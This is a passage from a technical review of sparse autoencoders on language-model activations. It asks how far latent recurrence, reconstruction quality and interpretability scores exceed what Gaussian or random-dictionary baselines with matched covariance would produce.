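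This measurement used real activations with very unequal variances, not Gaussian data. The encoder was random and untrained, so the measurement can't show how latents die during training. Yang and colleagues attribute the silent latents to the use of one threshold for all directions, whereas a real SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. The share of silent latents also depends on the sample size. If all latents fired equally often, 11% would still be silent after about 2,400 independent tokens, but only 0.01% after 10,000.

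### Do the same latents return with another seed?

If the data determine the dictionary, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that many latents don't recur. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one to one and maximize the average cosine between partners. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

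By this rule, 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Many of the latents without a match still had good automated explanations.

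Paulo and Belrose blame the many local optima of the SAE loss. On Gaussian data, the symmetries would add to the problem, because two runs could reach the lowest possible loss and still return different dictionaries.

For a whitened Gaussian, the 30% and 42% can be compared with a baseline of roughly zero, because the chance level of about 0.15 given earlier for this many directions is far below 0.7. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports this kind of chance level by matching two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size.

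For raw activations, a baseline of zero recurrence may be much too low. Two SAEs trained on the same elongated Gaussian would both put latents near its longest axes, and some of those latents would match. If nearly all the variance lay in about 25 equally strong directions, most decoder directions in one SAE would have a cosine above 0.7 with some direction in the other, even if both dictionaries were random within that space. A baseline from a random dictionary that ignores the covariance would miss this effect. A surrogate run with the same SAE settings measures how much recurrence the mean and covariance produce by themselves. Without it, a recurrence of 30% could come mostly from real higher-order structure or mostly from the covariance.

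The choice of SAE also has a large effect. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several types of SAE at similar sparsity, including JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary for several values of $k$ at once.

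| SAE type | L0 | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% |

The rotations derived above do not change the L1 penalty, so its advantage on real activations should not carry over to whitened Gaussian data. Recurrence can also be very low on real activations, so low recurrence does not prove that the data lack higher-order structure. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, but almost none at $k = 256$.

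The closest experiment to a surrogate run is another by Gerasimov and colleagues, who repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, which shows that the procedure doesn't produce the trained network's level of recurrence on just any activations. But the random network's activations need not be Gaussian, and their covariance was not matched to the trained network's, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the recurrence would remain on Gaussian data with matched covariance.

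Even latents that don't recur from run to run can reflect something reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs lay in similar subspaces, which had fewer effective dimensions than the subspaces of the stable latents. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data built from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the directions shared a single plane. The SAEs reliably recovered the other 80 directions. They also found the plane, but the latents within it reappeared in other runs only about 25% of the time.

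On a whitened Gaussian surrogate, the subspace shared by two runs would be the whole space, although the runs would have no latents in common. On a raw surrogate, the runs would tend to share the high-variance subspace. Overlap between subspaces therefore needs the same Gaussian baseline as overlap between latents.

Both runs on the surrogate need independent starting weights, or their dictionaries may agree because of the initialisation rather than the data. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one SAE design, the archetypal SAE, to shared initialisation. The developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that they also used the same seed throughout. Shared initialisation would inflate agreement especially on whitened Gaussian data, where only the starting weights could give the two dictionaries a common orientation.

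## How much worse is sparse reconstruction on Gaussian data?

At the same L0, SAEs reconstruct Gaussian data worse than sparse data, and they gain much less from a wider dictionary. For a real layer, the gap depends heavily on the covariance of its activations. If a few directions hold most of the variance, an SAE can also reconstruct the Gaussian copy well. The published comparisons with Gaussian data do not appear to match the full covariance, so they probably overstate how much of an SAE's score comes from higher-order structure.

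### Keeping the largest coordinates

The simplest sparse code keeps the largest coordinates of each sample and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the coordinates are independent with variance one, and the code keeps a fraction $p$ of them. For Gaussian data in many dimensions, it captures a share

$$p + 2t\,\phi(t)$$

of the variance, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $t$ is the size that a coordinate exceeds, in either direction, with probability $p$. For $p = 10\%$, $t$ is 1.645 and the share is 44%. For Laplace coordinates, which have heavier tails, the share is $p\,(1 + a + a^2/2)$ with $a = \ln(1/p)$, or 60%. If at most 10% of the coordinates are nonzero in any sample, the code captures everything.

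An SAE can implement this code with two latents in opposite directions for each coordinate, or 1,536 latents in 768 dimensions. With 32 latents active, it would explain 25% of the variance for Gaussian coordinates and 38% for Laplace coordinates.

An isotropic Gaussian is close to the worst case for a TopK SAE. If the dictionary consists of random directions spread evenly over all orientations, the share of a sample's squared length that it reconstructs depends on the angles between the sample and the directions. On average these angles are the same for every sample, so a random dictionary does as well, on average, on any data with equal variance in every direction as it does on the Gaussian. Training can improve on a random dictionary when the data have clusters or sparse features to match. The Gaussian has neither, so training can only space the directions more evenly.

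### What a wider dictionary adds

With one active latent out of $m$, the best choice captures about

$$\frac{2\ln m}{d}$$

of the variance of an isotropic Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, to leading order. For $d = 768$, this is 1.7% with 768 latents and 2.6% with 24,576, so a dictionary 32 times as wide adds less than one percentage point. (For random directions, the averages are slightly lower, about 1.3% and 2.2%.) On sparse data, by contrast, a new latent can match a feature that the dictionary lacked and remove nearly all the error which that feature caused.

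A similar estimate works for $k$ active latents. If the encoder picks the $k$ random directions that agree best with the sample, the explained variance is roughly

$$\frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \frac{k}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z^2 \mid z > t\right],$$

where $z$ is standard normal and exceeds $t$ with probability $k/m$. The 1 in the denominator accounts for interference, since each chosen direction also adds something unrelated to the sample. With $d = 768$ and $k = 32$, the estimate is 20% for 1,536 latents and 34% for 49,152. The error therefore falls from 80% to 66%, which corresponds to a power law in the width with an exponent of about −0.055.

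Gao and colleagues measured this exponent by training SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with 32 active latents. It was −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 Small. If these power laws held over the whole range, making the dictionary 32 times as wide would cut the remaining error by 13% on the noise and by 59% on the real activations. This is the clearest measured difference between SAEs trained on Gaussian data and on language model activations. But they do not mention giving the noise the same covariance as GPT-2's activations, so some of the difference could come from covariance.

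A high explained variance can also be misleading when the data are known to be sparse. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 random features in a 100-dimensional space. In one version of the experiment, each feature was active on 0.625% of samples, which gives an average of 20 active features per sample. Several types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. By the estimate above, a random dictionary with 3,200 latents, 20 of them active, would explain about 62% of the variance of an isotropic Gaussian in 100 dimensions. If the SAEs had a similar width and L0, they could have achieved most of their score without learning any of the features.

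### What the covariance adds

Real activations have unequal variances, which makes sparse reconstruction easier even when the data are Gaussian. Suppose 32 of 768 principal axes are strong and share a fixed part of the variance equally, while the other 736 share the rest. The table gives derived values of the explained variance for three ways of coding Gaussian data with this covariance.

| Variance on the 32 strong axes | PCA with the 32 strong axes | 32 largest coordinates of each sample | Limit for any code with 490 bits |
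|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (all axes equal) | 4% | 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Moving half of the variance onto 32 axes raises the sparse code's score from 25% to 55%, even though the data has no higher-order structure. Choosing different coordinates for each sample then improves little on PCA, because the strong axes are usually worth including.

The last column comes from rate-distortion theory, which gives the smallest squared error that any code can achieve with a given number of bits per sample. For a Gaussian with variances $\lambda_i$ along its principal axes, the smallest error $D$ and the number of bits $R$ are linked through a parameter $\theta$:

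$$D(\theta) = \sum_i \min(\theta, \lambda_i), \qquad R(\theta) = \sum_i \max\left(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}\right).$$

The ideal code assigns no bits to axes with variance below $\theta$ and leaves an error of $\theta$ on each of the others. If all $d$ variances are equal, the unexplained share of the variance is $2^{-2R/d}$.

To apply the limit to an SAE, we count the bits in its code. Listing which 32 of 32,768 latents are active takes about 362 bits. The latents' values are real numbers, so the bits they need depend on the precision. At 4 bits each, they add 128, for a total of 490. On the isotropic Gaussian, the random dictionary would explain about 32% of the variance at this width, well below the 59% limit for 490 bits. Real SAEs select latents with one simple encoder step and add up fixed directions, so we have no reason to expect them to reach the limit.

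The formula also limits how much a wider dictionary can reduce the error. Doubling the dictionary size $m$ adds one bit per active latent, so the smallest possible error on an isotropic Gaussian falls in proportion to $m^{-2k/d}$. For 32 active latents in 768 dimensions, the exponent is −0.083, far from the −0.26 measured on GPT-2 Small.

Among all distributions with the same covariance, the Gaussian needs the most bits for a given squared error. We should therefore expect an SAE to do worse on a Gaussian copy than on the real activations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any particular SAE because it is about the best possible codes.

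### A floor from PCA

PCA gives a minimum for how well an SAE should do on the Gaussian copy of a real layer. Delisle and Tan compared PCA with SAEs after removing the first principal component, which a few enormous activations often inflate. Their fixed PCA used the next 64 components for every token, while their adaptive PCA used the 64 components with the largest values for each token. They trained the SAEs on activations without the first component, using four latents per dimension and keeping 64 latents active at a time. The table shows how much of the remaining variance each method explained on real activations.

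| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 46% | 64% | 86% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 26% | 36% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 41% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 53% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 57% | 80% |

Fixed PCA would score the same on a Gaussian copy, and an SAE could match it there with a pair of opposed latents for each of the 64 components. A well-trained SAE should therefore explain at least 46% of this variance on the Gaussian copy of the GPT-2 layer, so higher-order structure should account for at most about 40 percentage points of its score on real activations. This maximum ranges from 22 to 47 points across the nine models that Delisle and Tan tested.

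The true contribution is probably smaller than these maxima, because an SAE can also do better than fixed PCA on Gaussian data. Adaptive PCA, which chooses components separately for each token, improves reconstruction of real activations, but we can't tell from its score how much it would help on the Gaussian copy. We could calculate this without training anything if we had the variances along all the principal axes.

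### Early comparisons with Gaussian data

Before SAEs became the standard tool, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested whether activations are sparse combinations of features. They used sparse coding, which learns a dictionary as an SAE does but finds each sample's coefficients by search instead of with an encoder. Their main measure, the normalised loss, is the sum of the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, divided by both the penalty's weight and the average size of the largest coefficient. It equals the number of active features if the reconstruction is perfect and all active features are equally strong.

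They tested the measure on synthetic data with 256 dimensions and 1,024 true features, and on three control datasets without a sparse linear structure:

- a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction;
- Gaussian directions with lengths redrawn from a very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution;
- random signs, with each coordinate independently positive or negative and of equal size.

The normalised loss clearly separated the sparse data from all three controls. The count of nonzero coefficients did not reliably separate them from the heavy-tailed control. Deng and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when there are many more features than dimensions, because the sparse data then start to look Gaussian.

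They then applied sparse coding to the token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 models. The decompositions explained over 90% of the variance in every model, and the normalised loss was much lower than for a standard Gaussian. They plot the difference in loss but don't give a number for it.

The standard Gaussian is isotropic, which particularly affects the normalised loss. If a few directions have very large variance, the largest coefficient grows and the normalised loss falls, even if the data are Gaussian. The comparison is therefore good evidence that embeddings differ from isotropic noise, but weaker evidence that they are sparse.

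### Heap and colleagues' frontiers

In their study of randomised networks, Heap and colleagues also trained standard SAEs on data and on Gaussian controls, and compared the best explained variance at each level of sparsity. They varied the L1 penalty from 0.001 to 100 and plotted explained variance against several measures of sparsity, including L0. Their toy data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active per sample. They also used GloVe word vectors with 50 to 300 dimensions.

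| Data | Difference from the Gaussian control |
|---|---|
| Toy sparse data | Much sparser at the same explained variance |
| GloVe vectors | Smaller gap than for the toy data |
| Toy data and control, after the same kind of random two-layer network | Only slightly sparser |

The toy results come from ten random seeds with 10,000 samples, and the GloVe results from one seed with 400,000 word vectors. Heap and colleagues also list Pythia token embeddings as an input, but they plot frontiers only for toy data and GloVe.

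The controls do not appear to match the full covariance. Heap and colleagues describe them as Gaussians with the same "mean and standard deviation" or the same "mean and variance" as the data, and never mention covariances between coordinates. Matching only the variances would spread the control's variance more evenly across directions than the data's, making the control harder to reconstruct. Quigley's sample of GloVe vectors had a participation ratio of 134 out of a possible 300, so its variance is far from evenly spread. Even if all 512 features in the toy data were independent and equally common, random matrix theory predicts that the variances along the principal axes would range from about 0.09 to 2.9 times the average. A covariance-matched control should therefore narrow both gaps, probably more for GloVe, where the gap was already smaller.

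Both the sparse and the Gaussian inputs became easier to reconstruct after passing through the random network. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that random networks may make their inputs sparser. But random weights also produce correlated outputs with unequal variances, so some of the improvement could come from the covariance. To separate the two explanations, one would fit a new Gaussian to the network's outputs and train an SAE on samples from it.

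In the trained Pythia models with noise in place of token embeddings, reconstruction errors tended to increase across layers, while they decreased in the other versions of the model. Heap and colleagues had expected the noise to become less Gaussian, and thus easier to reconstruct, as it passed through the layers. Without the covariance at each layer, we can't say whether the activations lacked sparse structure or only spread their variance over more directions.

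### The error that width does not remove

Real activations need not be either sparse or Gaussian. They could be a sum of sparse features and a Gaussian-like remainder, and an SAE would then reconstruct the first part well and the second part poorly. Gao and colleagues proposed this to explain a constant in their scaling laws. For SAEs on GPT-4 with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, they fitted the unexplained variance as

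$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on $n$. With the fitted values, the second term is about 20% of the variance for 32 active latents and 16% for 512. For 32 active latents out of a million, the formula gives an error of 36%, and more than half of that comes from the second term.

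The constant can't be a true limit, because an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct anything. But a Gaussian remainder would still look like a constant in practice. With an exponent of −0.04, its error would fall by only 15% as the dictionary grew 64-fold, and a curve fitted over that range could easily include it as a constant. Gao and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and say they do not fully understand the term. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats the term's origin as unresolved, and notes that a constant extrapolated from a fit is not a proved lower limit for every method.

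In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the SAE's error vector from the activation, and called the part that the regression missed nonlinear error. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. In middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, wider dictionaries reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant at a fixed L0.

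Their own test suggests that the constant nonlinear part is not a Gaussian remainder. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are sparse sums of known directions, and passed them through the SAE again. They added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate a dense remainder, and to the output to imitate errors introduced by the SAE. The input noise appeared mainly in the linear error, where the estimated size of the remainder had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise. The output noise appeared mainly in the nonlinear error.

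A Gaussian-like remainder would therefore mostly be linear error that remains however wide the SAE is. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 2 9B, where the fitted total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. The evidence is indirect because it relies on extrapolating to dictionaries that nobody has trained. The method also failed on artificial data built from random vectors, even without added noise, so its estimates depend on how closely an SAE's reconstructions resemble real features.

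### What the same test would give on noise

Much of the linear error would also appear on a Gaussian copy. Let $x$ be an activation measured from the mean, $\hat x$ its reconstruction, $e = x - \hat x$ the error and $F$ the unexplained share of the variance. If the SAE's output has the best overall scale, then $\mathbb{E}[e\cdot\hat x] = 0$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[e\cdot x] = \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = F\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

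Predicting the error as $F x$ then explains a share $F$ of it, whatever the data. If an SAE left 66% of an isotropic Gaussian unexplained, at least 66% of its error would be linearly predictable, even though the error contains no unlearned features.

Engels and colleagues found that the predicted error and the activation had a cosine of only about 0.5, so their regression had not merely found such a rescaling. But a Gaussian with unequal variances could also produce this cosine. If an SAE reproduced the high-variance directions and ignored the low-variance ones, its error would be an entirely linear function of the activation. The cosine would be exactly 0.5 if the ignored directions held a quarter of the variance.

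The same identity affects a comparison in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller and less linearly predictable errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The paper concludes that the specialised SAEs had learned linear features that the general ones missed. This may well be right, but a lower $F$ also lowers the minimum share of the error that is linearly predictable.

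Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function of the activation could predict 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the reconstruction error. This would be much harder to reproduce with Gaussian data. In a Gaussian copy, a sample and its mirror image on the other side of the mean are equally likely. If the dictionary covers both sides equally well, their errors have the same length, but a linear function that predicts an above-average error for one must predict a below-average error for the other. A linear function should therefore predict almost none of the variation. Sparse features that are either off or positive break this symmetry, so they are a simple explanation for the high values on real activations.

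### Noise or curvature?

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) attribute the leftover error to geometry instead of noise. If activations lie on a curved surface, a combination of a few fixed directions can only approximate it, much as a flat tile can't fit a sphere. They analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, a single measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly the error fell as SAE width increased. Six layers had enough SAE widths to fit a constant error term, and this term was larger at layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension.

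They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, varying curvature and intrinsic dimension independently. Intrinsic dimension mainly predicted how quickly the error fell, and curvature mainly predicted the error that remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

However, the flat surfaces do not rule out a Gaussian remainder. They had at most 16 dimensions, so the SAEs' 32 active latents were enough to reconstruct every point with one latent per dimension. A flat Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions would leave a large error even though it has no curvature.

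The curvature measure may not distinguish between the two explanations in real activations either. Zaher and colleagues estimate curvature from how far neighbouring points lie from a local flat approximation, and random scatter in many directions should also increase that distance. Computing the measure on a Gaussian copy of each layer would test this. If the copies showed the same differences between layers, the covariance would be enough to explain them.

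## Can latents from a structureless baseline still receive high interpretability scores?

They can, if the scoring uses real activations and the text they came from. Real activations differ from word to word, and even a random direction picks up some of those differences. Scores fall to chance only when the activations are unrelated to the text.

Samples from a Gaussian surrogate don't come from any passage of text. Chanin (2026) had the same problem when auditing SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin could check several of the benchmark's tests on synthetic activations with known features, but not automated interpretability, which needs real text.

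### Two ways to score a surrogate

One option is to pair each surrogate sample with a token picked at random from real text. Whether a latent fires is then independent of the text, and so of anything a language model predicts from the text. If half of the test examples are positive and the model answers "fires" with probability $q$, its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\,q + \tfrac12\,(1-q) = \tfrac12,$$

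whatever the description says. (This requires new test examples, since a model can always tailor a description to the examples it has seen.) A score above chance would therefore reveal a fault in the scoring procedure, but a score at chance tells us nothing about the latents.

The other option is to train the SAE on the surrogate and then run it on real activations, each of which corresponds to a token. The latents can then score high even though the training data had no higher-order structure, because the real activations do have it.

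A rough calculation shows how a latent from a structureless baseline could score well. Suppose a language has 50,000 equally common words, the word itself accounts for 90% of the variance of the whitened activations, as it might in an early layer, and everything is otherwise Gaussian. If a latent points in a random direction and fires on one token in a thousand, its firings would be spread over roughly 100 unrelated words. But the 15 strongest firings in a million tokens would typically come from only about six of those words, with one word supplying six or seven of the 15. A description based on the strongest examples would name these words and predict the strong firings well, but miss most of the weak ones.

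### Fuzzing and detection

The two most common scoring methods, detection and fuzzing, test how well a model can use a latent's description to predict where the latent activates. In detection, the model reads new passages and decides which of them contain a token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model decides whether those tokens activate the latent. Fuzzing therefore also tests whether the description identifies the right words within a passage. Simulation, an older method that takes much more compute, asks the model to predict the latent's value on every token and correlates the predictions with the real values.

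EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with its pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, researchers can afford to include a baseline.

Heap and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

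### Random networks, real text

In their study of randomised networks, Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each Pythia model.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
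| Re-randomised throughout | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | One random vector for each token |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and 64 latents per dimension, then scored 100 random latents from each SAE by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained network and the three randomised ones had overlapping scores. In Pythia-70M the randomised networks scored lower, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Only the control scored near chance. The pattern was similar when they trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

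The scores also depended little on the quality of the SAE. For Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and only four latents active at a time reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its interpretability scores were similar.

The last two rows of the table give the most informative comparison. Both networks receive Gaussian vectors as input. In the network with random weights throughout, the word "papers" has the same vector every time it occurs, so a latent can respond to that word. In the control, the vector for "papers" is different each time, and the activations contain no information about which words the text contains. Like the first test above, the control therefore pairs activations with unrelated text. Its scores should be at chance whether or not the activations are Gaussian, as Heap and colleagues expected. The result confirms that the scoring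 procedure works, but it doesn't show how latents trained on Gaussian data would score on real activations.

The language model still wrote fluent descriptions for the control. It described one latent as firing on prepositions and articles that bind phrases together, and another as firing on function words that connect or modify the words around them. Their scores were 0.53 and 0.57. A plausible description is therefore not evidence until someone has tested it on new text.

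Latents from random networks may get unusually high interpretability scores on text. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that many concepts in language correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or easy to see in the input.

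### Single words are easy to describe

To find out what the randomised latents had learned, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, across its strongest examples, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

It is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and grows as the activity spreads.

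The randomised networks tended to have low entropy at every depth. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer. The control had high entropy throughout, and we would expect the same from a Gaussian surrogate paired with random text.

A latent from layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B at initialization illustrates low entropy by responding to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Its three strongest examples concern staff at a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics running shoes. A latent from layer 20 of the trained model fires on parts of celebrities' names, such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman. Its entropy is higher than that of a control latent from layer 0 (0.64 compared with 0.56), but its fuzzing score is also higher (0.90 compared with 0.50).

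Only the trained network had latents that combined high entropy with high scores. In the randomised networks, latents with higher entropy tended to score lower. The average interpretability score doesn't show this difference because it counts a detector for one word as much as a detector for a more abstract category.

A commenter made the same point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the paper. The commenter wrote that single-token latents are the easiest to score because "activates on this token" is a simple hypothesis to test, and quoted a check from Anthropic's first SAE paper, published in 2023. Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer network with random weights and found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code, and the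 researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them.

Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained high detection scores for latents from SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents recurred with another seed, so a latent can be easy to describe without being reproducible.

### How Gaussian is the control?

The control's activations start out as independent Gaussian vectors, but they pass through a trained network before they reach an SAE. In *Reachability and Asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer Dynamics*, Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua (2026) studied how Gaussian inputs change as they pass through a transformer.

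In a simplified transformer with infinitely many tokens, they prove that a Gaussian input stays exactly Gaussian. The surprising step is attention, the part of the network that mixes information between tokens. A token $x$ receives a weighted average of all tokens $y$, with weights proportional to $e^{y^\top Bx}$, which a learned matrix $V$ then transforms. If the tokens follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, weighting them in this way only shifts their mean by $\Sigma Bx$. The result is

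$$V(\mu + \Sigma B x),$$

which is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and such functions turn Gaussians into Gaussians. The proof also assumes that the feedforward layers are linear up to a constant, which they aren't in real networks.

They therefore fed 8,192 independent Gaussian vectors at a time into two trained networks, the language model ModernBERT and the small vision model Tiny-DeiT. At each layer they measured the distance between the activations and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The distance stayed fairly small through the early and middle layers and rose abruptly in the deeper ones.

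This suggests that Heap and colleagues' control is close to Gaussian for part of the network, but the evidence is indirect because neither network is a Pythia model. One of the two distance measures also averages over one-dimensional projections, and Diaconis and Freedman proved that most such projections of high-dimensional data can look Gaussian even if the data are not.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

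Korznikov and colleagues came closer to the second test, in which latents from a structureless source meet real activations. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding one part at or near its random starting values:

- The Frozen Decoder has fixed random decoder directions and a trained encoder.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
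- The Frozen Encoder has fixed random encoder directions, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They drew the random directions in two ways. The "iso" directions are spread evenly over all orientations. For the "cov" directions, they estimated the covariance of the activations from 100,000 tokens, drew samples from a zero-mean Gaussian with that covariance, and scaled each sample to length one. The directions in a cov decoder are therefore Gaussian surrogate samples, apart from the mean and the scaling.

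The table shows their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. The SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token. All values are averages over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder, cov | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
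| Frozen Decoder, iso | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, iso | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder, iso | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single most relevant latent. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Causal editing replaces some latents for the word "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

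The iso decoder's explained variance is about what we would expect for Gaussian data. The previous section's estimate for random dictionaries gives 41% for Gemma-2-2B and 30% for Llama-3-8B at these settings, and the measured values are 43% and 40% in two layers of Gemma and 27% in Llama. The iso decoder therefore seems to gain little from higher-order structure in the activations. Its best single latent still classifies concepts with 67% accuracy, because the trained encoder and the probe both use real data.

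Switching from iso to cov directions raised explained variance by 14 to 16 percentage points in all three layers, which directly measures how much a random dictionary gains from the right covariance. Probing accuracy rose by about two points in both Gemma layers but fell by two in Llama.

### Which baseline matched the trained SAE?

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every metric. The probing score is from the Frozen Decoder with cov directions, and the editing score is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The interpretability score also appears to be from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, though the main text gives it as 0.88.

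It is also doubtful that the Soft-Frozen Decoder is structureless. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any given feature. But each direction only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore end with a cosine of 0.6 to it, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Even with the limit tightened to 0.95, explained variance was 0.69, far above the 0.43 of a decoder that couldn't move at all. These small movements, which are learned from real activations, therefore improve reconstruction considerably.

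The fully frozen decoders edit less well than their scores suggest, because the score averages whether the targeted fact changes and whether other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. This reading is supported by a failed run on Llama-3-8B, in which a JumpReLU SAE with a cov decoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Measured from 0.5, the cov decoder in the table achieves only about a quarter of the trained SAE's editing performance. The corresponding share for probing is 87%, so probing is much weaker evidence of a meaningful dictionary than editing.

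### When the firing itself is random

An interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A trained encoder can learn this from real activations whatever direction the latent adds to the reconstruction, so pairing it with a random decoder doesn't measure how well random latents would score.

The Frozen Encoder is a better test than the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents per SAE, each from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then predict whether the latent was active in each of 100 passages, half of which had activated it. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents reached an accuracy above 0.7. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, so practically none of the 200 would have exceeded 0.7 by luck. Random firing is therefore sometimes interpretable, but much less often than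 the Soft-Frozen Decoder's mean score of 0.88 might suggest.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) compared trained and untrained latents more directly. The trained latents came from a public SAE with 65,536 latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the untrained ones from a random matrix of the same size applied to the same activations. Both kept the 24 largest values for each token. Shen used each set to predict whether clinical trials would be completed, and had a language model name the latents that the predictor relied on. Shen then gave a second model only the name and had it pick out the passages on which the latent was active. A name passed if the correlation between the model's choices and the latent's activity was at least 0.7.

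| Latents | Passed with the strongest examples | Passed with weak examples included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 46% | 25% |
| Individual neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

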